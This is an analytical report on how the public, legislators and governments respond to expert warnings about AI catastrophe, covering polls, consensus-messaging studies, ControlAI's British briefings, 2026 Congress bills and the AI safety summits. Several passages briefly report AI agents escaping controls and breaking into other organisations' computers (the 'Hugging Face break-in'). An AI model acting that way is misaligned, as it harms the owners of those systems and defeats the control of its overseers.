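AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave such different estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that nobody can truthfully tell the public that 97% of them expect one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts cluster around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

Disagreement among experts could weaken a warning considerably. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can reduce public support for environmental policy. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* lists studies in which people's estimates of scientific agreement fell after they read material from sceptical organisations, or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space. A news report that quotes Geoffrey Hinton beside Yann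 LeCun might have the same effect, even though their disagreement is real.

Whether learning the true level of expert agreement raises or lowers concern also depends on what people believed beforehand. The Americans in the 2015 climate experiment guessed on average that 67% of scientists agreed, so the true figure was nearly always higher than they had thought. No pollster seems to have asked the public what share of AI researchers fear a catastrophe. People who think only fringe researchers do would be startled to hear that half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. But a person who had read Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone might have guessed that 90% fear a catastrophe, and be relieved by the same finding.

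Campaigners could choose a claim that more experts accept. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 72% of the researchers in the same AI Impacts survey wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. But a reader who takes 97% agreement to mean that scientists have settled a question may take 72% to mean that they are still arguing about it.

The closest experiments on AI concern its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about socially beneficial uses of AI. The messages raised perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn increased support for AI research. So the gateway may work for AI, but an industry could use it to reassure people just as campaigners could use it to worry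 them. These effects were indirect too, so Kahan's objection may apply. No large published experiment seems to have tested the effect of telling people how many experts accept or reject the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

If people rejected warnings mainly because of who gave them, those who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement should have mentioned it. Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Among the 31% who disagreed this time, the most common reasons were:

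| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Most people objected to the claim itself, and many said that pandemics, nuclear war or climate change were more serious. Suspicion of the signatories was not on the list of reasons. Younger people were more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43%, compared with 28% of older people). Some people who ranked other problems higher might still support precautions against AI, because a person can think nuclear war is the greater danger and also want governments and companies to test AI models.

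This is only moderate evidence that the speaker doesn't matter. People often don't know why they hold an opinion and make up a reason when asked. The respondents were also explaining their reaction to one sentence, and may not have been thinking about who signed it. They answered in 2023, before the companies whose leaders signed it were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Changing the speaker

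In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang tested the effect of the source directly by giving 635 Chinese adults the same warning and changing only the name attached to it (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). Participants spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post appeared to come from scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Participants then rated how credible it was and how much they feared AI.

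In June, Zhang published the data and a description of the design, but not the findings. The experiment had roughly 106 people for each source, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences between two sources, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The results might not apply outside China, particularly for posts from the government. The sources also don't include former employees or opposition politicians, who have given some of the most prominent warnings in the United States.

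The American evidence is weaker because Engagious made two changes to its focus-group script at once, removing the AI executives and adding the Hugging Face break-in. Independent scientists may not be well received either. *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025), by Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, though views of AI scientists depended less on respondents' politics.

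Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best-known warning from a former employee. Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* observes that many people had long regarded talk of extinction as part of industry hype, and that the reaction to Coxon was much bigger and quite different. This may be because he had quit, but his post also came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Evan Hubinger, who had not quit, publicly agreed with him. A chief executive who posted the same words that week might have drawn just as much attention.

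### Distrust of AI companies

AI company leaders are among the most vocal people warning about AI, and few Americans trust them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, and 74% had little or none. Yet 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) were both distrustful and worried.

Distrust evidently doesn't stop people from worrying, and it may make them worry more. Someone who thinks AI executives are greedy and careless could dismiss their warnings as a sales pitch, or could conclude that such people are building something dangerous. The second reaction seems common. The Straits Times reported that 73% of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

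### The marketing objection

People who call extinction talk marketing have different theories about what the companies are selling. One theory is that a frightening product sounds powerful. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* argues that such warnings excite investors, and calls it curious that Coxon resigned when Anthropic was about to sell shares at a projected valuation of $2 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar accusation when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because criminals might misuse it. He called the restriction "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. OpenAI soon restricted access to one of its own security tools.

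Another theory is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Five months earlier, however, he had called losing control of a superintelligence a legitimate worry, but one that people were exaggerating far beyond the evidence.

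GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* suggests that a slowdown would suit companies that are struggling to pay for and build enough data centres. It describes their leaders as partly sincere and partly acting in their financial interest, which is probably closer to the truth than either extreme.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that takes the danger seriously, calls all such theories clearly false. It argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. Some people have also risked or given up a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

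The point about independent experts is the strongest, because most researchers in AI Impacts' survey were academics with no company to promote. The blog overstates it in places. It describes Hinton as having no affiliation with a major AI company, but he had only just left Google when he began warning publicly. Early sincerity also doesn't guarantee sincerity now, since someone who was afraid in 2013 could still choose the timing and wording of a warning in 2026 to please investors.

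The warnings also seem to be unpopular within the industry. In January 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers", according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. In August the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fuelled opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that he talked about benefits as much as risks, and blamed the backlash on a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). If Baker is right, the warnings are poor advertising to the public, though they might still appeal to investors, who can profit from a product that most people dislike.

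Someone who warns against their own interest is more credible because an insincere person would have little reason to do the same. Say an outsider thinks it equally likely that a speaker does or doesn't believe the danger is real. She thinks 60% of executives who believed in it would warn the public, and so would 50% of those who didn't, because warnings attract investors. Hearing an executive's warning should then raise her confidence that he is sincere only from 50% to 55%:

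0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55

Now suppose that 10% of employees who believed in the danger would resign and give up their shares over it, but only 0.5% of those who didn't. A resignation should raise her confidence in that employee's sincerity to 95%:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005) = 0.95

These percentages are invented, but they show why a rare act that requires sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a common one that may be profitable. A sincere person can still be wrong, and GZERO Media complained that Coxon gave a vague answer when pressed on how AI would end humanity, saying it might be through a new virus or a hacking attack on infrastructure.

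AI companies' actions when a warning might lead to a law show more about their motives than their writing does. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* compares them to oil companies that endorsed a global climate agreement in 2015. Many of those companies backed a worldwide carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while lobbying against laws they disliked. The theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing looks stronger if they call for a slowdown and then fight every binding rule, and weaker if they support rules that would cost them more than they would cost their rivals.

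Anthropic's proposals are hard to classify on this test. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a bill the company promotes would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo considers that threshold callous. A high threshold probably also spares smaller competitors with weaker models, the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts.

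The timing of warnings could help to test the investor theory. If companies' warnings cluster in the weeks before they raise money and academics' warnings don't, investors are probably part of the audience. This wouldn't show how many people believe the marketing theory, which none of the September polls seems to have measured.

### Liberals and conservatives

Concern about AI used to have little to do with politics. In 2023 YouGov found liberals and conservatives about equally concerned that AI would end the human race. As late as October 2025, Travis M.'s *Study Report*, a survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, found that political views did not predict people's overall concern about AI. Of 16 specific worries, including superintelligence, only two were notably linked to politics, with conservatives slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The study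 concluded that concern about AI had not yet become political.

By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in YouGov's polls were concerned about extinction, a gap of 17 points. In YouGov's poll for *The Economist* that month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In an Associated Press poll in October, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

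Politico's September poll seems to contradict this. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* saw little difference between Republicans and Democrats in it, and The Blaze wrote that both sides had the same fear. The figures, which divide people by how they voted in 2024, are less harmonious:

| Answer | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
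| Significant risk | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% |

Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters chose the most extreme answer, which may be why commentators saw unity. But the first three rows add up to 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters. Fear of extinction is common in both groups but more common among Harris voters, and the gap is about as wide on whether to pause.

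The parties agree more about general aims and local effects. About eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told the Associated Press that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Common Dreams reported that roughly 60% of voters in each party supported limits on new data centres. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important, so they may have more reasons to hesitate when asked about slowing AI down.

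A party cue is a position that a political leader takes and followers adopt as their own, and Trump has given a clear one on AI. He called the fears about AI a hoax, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, and rejected a slowdown because China might overtake the United States. Followers who believe the fears are a hoax should become less worried, but those who accept only the point about China could stay just as worried and still oppose a pause.

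In the YouGov figures, though, the whole gap came from liberals becoming more worried, not from conservatives becoming less worried. Without Trump, worry might have risen as much among conservatives as it did among liberals, but two polls three years apart can't show whether it would have. YouGov may also have collected its answers before he dismissed the September warnings.

Liberals could have become more worried for reasons unrelated to what Trump said about extinction. People tend to be gloomier about the country when the other party holds the White House. That would also fit the 2023 result, when Joe Biden was president and conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried. Liberals also care more about some of AI's other effects. In September, only about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about its impact on the environment, a much smaller share than of Democrats. If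 liberals have turned against AI in general, their stated concern about extinction would probably rise too, as Americans' did in the spring of 2025.

Conservatives have also heard the opposite message from Steve Bannon, who remains close to Trump and wants to slow AI development. In September he and Bernie Sanders headlined the same Washington event on the subject. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, which is more than Democrats alone could account for. A much better test of Trump's influence would be a poll that compared Republicans before and after his remarks and separated those who admire him from those who don't. If he changed Republicans' minds, concern should have fallen mainly among his admirers.

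Even a strong party cue might not make people ignore experts. In the 2015 climate experiment, Republicans raised their estimate of scientific agreement more than Democrats did, though partly because they started lower and had more room to move. The 27-country study found larger effects on people with right-leaning views and on those with little trust in climate scientists. Kahan cites two experiments in which the message backfired among Americans who support free markets and among politically sophisticated Republicans. But all these messages described near-unanimous agreement among scientists, which a truthful message about AI catastrophe could not do.

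## How lawmakers and officials respond

### Emails to state legislators

Lawmakers hear from experts in ways that most voters don't, such as emails, private briefings and hearings. The best evidence on whether this gets their attention is a field experiment on American state legislators, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, others expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank. Each email also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. They counted the offices that clicked on links to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

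Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers took to mean that the two worked equally well. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control group's plain background (an invented figure), 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI.

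A click shows that someone in the office was curious, but that person may have been an aide, and the legislator may never have heard about the email. A click also doesn't show agreement, since people click on things they want to argue with. The emails didn't concern catastrophe. According to an account in The Living Library, their stories included competition between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The emails went out in late 2021, when legislators probably received far fewer messages about AI than they do now. Because the same think tank sent every email, the experiment can't show whether a famous scientist would have received more clicks than an unknown one.

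A message can also attract lawmakers' attention while reducing their support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could make state legislators less supportive of early childcare policies. To learn whether experts change lawmakers' positions, researchers therefore have to measure those positions, not just attention.

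Adam Zelizer ran an experiment on briefings in a Southern state legislature. As he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills he picked at random. This let him compare about 300 cases in which a legislator heard a briefing on a bill with about 900 in which the legislator didn't. The Niskanen Center introduces his findings as an optimistic account of lawmakers. But Zelizer was working for a caucus of legislators, which gave him access that few AI safety researchers have, and legislators can support an ordinary bill without believing that humanity might end. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI catastrophe.

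### What officials think of the risk

There seems to be no published survey of members of Congress or British MPs that includes the questions about extinction used in public polls. The closest equivalents are studies of local politicians and security specialists.

Researchers surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to create significant risks for society between 2025 and 2050, though "significant risks" could mean many things short of catastrophe. Like YouGov's British surveys, these two can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the 2023 warnings.

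A newer survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), asked about catastrophe directly. Most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in order to keep pursuing global AI leadership. This result isn't comparable with polls that asked people how large the risk was, because someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe might find even that intolerable.

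The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports 111 respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, supported the project. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, presents the respondents as the people "actually responsible for national security", but they included former under secretaries and retired senior officers. People who have left government can speak more frankly than those still in it, but they have less power to act on their views.

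The public appears to want governments to do more about AI. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted a ban on developing AI smarter than humans (Perrigo, 2025, *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*). In the United States, Annenberg's survey found that people think politicians haven't done enough to rein in AI, the Miami Herald reported.

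Politicians might be doing less about AI than voters want because they misjudge voters' views, but no published study seems to have asked legislators to estimate how worried their constituents are about AI. A field experiment on climate policy suggests how they might respond to accurate information. Researchers gave some local officials figures on their constituents' views and invited them to a webinar. On average, the figures didn't make officials more interested. Among American officials, however, those who received the figures were more interested, and more willing to make policy commitments, where local support for climate action was higher. Telling legislators how worried their constituents are about AI might therefore help only where many constituents are worried.

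Policymakers may also respond less to voters' fears about catastrophe than to voters' fears about money. Researchers who compared the timing of messages about AI found that federal policymakers' attention tended to follow the public's, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans in their own state.

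### How often it comes up

No one seems to publish a regular count of how often catastrophic AI risk comes up in Congress or Parliament. *What Washington Says About AGI* collects statements by individual members of Congress. Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer, another congressman, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Lieu has a computer science degree, so neither man's example shows what a typical member thinks after reading about a warning.

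Anyone counting lawmakers' speeches on AI risk would need to record who helped write them. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He then quoted the head of the security service MI5 and the 2023 extinction statement, so campaigners had helped bring the scientists' warning to Parliament.

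### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, and its main method in Britain is to brief politicians one at a time. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that about three staff began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

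Both numbers come from the campaign. lgonza and a co-writer disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on their draft. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names supporters, so outsiders can check some of the signatures, but not the meetings. The post also gives the signatories as about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, apparently by dividing all 125 by the membership of Westminster alone. On the same basis, the 93 who sit there would be 6.6%.

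The campaign's statement refers to the 2023 extinction warning and adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that the government should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A politician could agree with all of this and still think extinction very unlikely. ControlAI later began arguing for a ban on superintelligence, as it explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, so a signature from 2025 doesn't show support for a ban.

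ControlAI calculates that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support it signed after a meeting. If all 160 meetings had been with different politicians of that kind, about 78 would have signed:

160 × 0.485 = 78

Roughly 47 of the 125 were therefore probably supporters already or signed without a meeting. The 48.5% may also overstate the effect of a briefing, because politicians who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore it. ControlAI could measure its effect by inviting a random half of its remaining targets this year and the rest next year, then comparing what the two halves said and signed in the meantime.

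ControlAI's campaign has recruited quickly compared with other campaigns. It gained about 94 signatories a year, while Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected the signatures of 412 MPs, but only on a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to sign. The Big Ask also led to the Climate Change Act within three and a half years. ControlAI's campaign had not produced a law by May 2026, when it had been running for less than half that time.

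ControlAI's work has led to proposed laws. In March 2026 Labour's Alex Sobel and MPs from two other parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May. Sobel also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.

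The government's position seems to have moved less than Parliament's. In December 2025, when more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for binding rules, the government maintained that existing rules were sufficient (Digital Watch, *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*). In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, said in a written answer that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that British politicians increasingly supported such recognition.

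Ministers hear far more from AI companies than from campaigners. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of those meetings were probably about investment or public services, and ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. But the gap means that many backbenchers could sign a warning while ministers still heard mostly from the companies they might regulate.

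Briefings can also make researchers more visible. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026. ControlAI says this work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger testified. If so, any correlation between researchers' prominence and politicians' interest could arise partly because interested politicians invite researchers to speak.

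### Congress in autumn 2026

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The full text followed on 23 September. It defined superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The bill was nonetheless unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

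Sanders also invited senators of both parties to a private briefing, which Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The briefing took place on 16 September. When asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*). He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl".

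John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who took part in a closed Capitol briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, which cites NBC News. Because it was a briefing rather than a hearing, nobody testified under oath or kept a record, and outsiders know only what participants told journalists afterwards. Hinton proposed a law requiring advanced models to have a way of switching them off. Rand Paul, another Republican senator, worried that this would hold back innovation. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said very little time was left to gain real control over AI agents.

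Hinton, a Nobel laureate, spoke at a briefing in the Capitol, but most of the people he needed to persuade did not attend, so the briefing is a weak test of whether experts change minds. A Democrat who came to hear him and later votes for a safety bill might well have done so anyway.

The House left Washington for the election that week, although some Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session until it passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. When AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI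 execs feted at White House* (2026).

Democrats then gained control of both chambers of Congress in the 3 November election, winning at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take their seats in January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). This doesn't contradict the poll in which only 6% put AI in their top two issues, because the exit poll question combined AI with data centres and didn't make voters choose between issues.

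The main proposals in Congress had got this far by the beginning of December:

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Make developers of the most powerful models manage and report risks | Introduced; Democratic sponsor rewriting it |
| Limits on exporting AI chips to China | Keep the most advanced chips out of China | Sponsors seeking a place in the annual defence bill |
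| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Change federal permits and protect electricity customers from data centre costs | Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it; amendments and final vote to come |

None of these had become law. Keith (2026), writing on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the old Congress ends in January, and their sponsors have to start again. The bill with the most Senate support dealt with permits and electricity prices, which also matter to people who haven't heard of superintelligence.

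More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Beyer is one of its leaders. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and they and outside groups want to examine whether those companies disclose safety incidents. Some future chairs were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

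### What else could have moved lawmakers

Sanders's office said his bill was necessary because AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently escaped controls or accessed other organisations' computers without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders also cited a July warning from more than 1,000 "scientists" at top AI companies, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*. He apparently meant *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by AI company employees, not all of whom were scientists. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also cited scientists' warnings.

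Politicians' stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because politicians who have already made up their minds also find scientists' warnings useful to quote. Dates are more informative. Sanders announced the bill before both Hinton's briefing and Dario Amodei's call to slow down, so neither can have caused it. The break-in and the employees' letter both came in July, so dates alone can't separate their effects. Sanders had also called for a pause earlier.

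Researchers and incidents can also influence lawmakers together. Eight days after OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports on the break-in, Sanders began his announcement with lines from messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged, probably taken from those reports. Without people who knew how to investigate the agents' behaviour, the break-in might have reached Congress as another hacking story. In this case, safety researchers may have influenced lawmakers more by explaining the break-in than by predicting a catastrophe.

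The FRONTIER Act changed between June and November. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had a draft ready by 4 June, before the break-in. It would have stopped states from making certain AI rules for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November Trahan outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

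Hinton had warned reporters about AI designing better AI two months earlier, which may have influenced that last change. But the expanded reporting is an obvious response to the break-in, and after the election Trahan had less need to compromise with Republicans. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Comparing the two versions can't show which experts Trahan and her staff had consulted, though her notes or her staff's emails might.

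Competition with China gives officials reasons to oppose some AI restrictions and support others. It is one of President Trump's reasons for rejecting a slowdown, and it helps explain why House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. A scandal over Nvidia's sales to China gave that effort momentum in November. A law that keeps advanced chips out of China might also please people who fear losing control of AI, but its passage would be weak evidence that Congress shares that fear.

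Industry lobbying is a plausible reason why bills stall, though the industry has often lost. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two failed attempts by Republican leaders to limit state rules through Congress, after which Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. An executive order can't simply erase state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts was a statute. But opponents of regulation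 can still avoid federal rules if Congress passes no law.

Party control matters for the same reason. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, and examined how it became partisan. Some Republicans still support safety rules. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew his proposal earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

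Some of the new Democrats won their seats on other AI issues. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also called for a pause on AI development. Many of his voters may have wanted only to stop the data centres, but from January he will also be able to vote for a pause.

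## Government bodies, summits and reports as signals

### How an official act can alarm or reassure

An institutional signal is any act by a government, company or scientific body that shows outsiders how seriously it takes a danger. A government sends one when it opens an institute to study a danger.

A signal is more believable when it costs the sender money, as when an employee gives up shares to resign. A minister can give a speech about AI for almost nothing, but hiring a hundred engineers means taking money from something else. Official acts also carry authority, like the person in a vest who got people to leave a room in Katja Grace's example. And an institute that keeps publishing test results gives journalists reasons to run new stories, which a one-time event like the extinction statement does not.

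The same act can also reassure people by suggesting that the risk is being dealt with. Rishi Sunak conveyed both concern and reassurance in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI safety summit. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, then added that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this right now.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

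The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. This wording covered both misuse and loss of control. Getting both the United States and China to sign took diplomatic effort, but the declaration committed the signatories only to further talks, not to spending or new laws.

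At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, promised to publish policies stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Keeping that second promise could be very expensive, but each company set its own limits and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them.

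Governments then began to talk more about growth. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, though Britain complained partly that it didn't cover national security enough. Only the first summit had "safety" in its title. France called its event the AI Action Summit, and India called the one it held in New Delhi in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

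There is little evidence that the Bletchley summit changed public opinion. Neither Americans' concern in YouGov's polls nor searches for "AI extinction" rose noticeably after it. But American polls are a poor test of a British summit's effect, and no pollster seems to have asked Britons the same question just before and just after it. No one seems to have measured whether newspapers wrote more about AI catastrophe once the summits began, either.

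By the end of 2024, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to computing power. Some of these countries might have acted anyway, but they copied the name and much of the design from the British and American institutes, so imitation probably played a part.

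### The safety institutes and their new names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, but the government had promised most of the initial money earlier. The institute grew out of a taskforce that was promised £100 million in April 2023, before Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement or the summit, so none of those can have caused that decision. The taskforce's original job also included helping Britain build up its own AI industry. Congress gave the American institute, also announced in November 2023, up to $10 million for 2024. That is less than a tenth of the British sum, from a country with an economy about eight times as large, although Britain's money had to last longer than a year.

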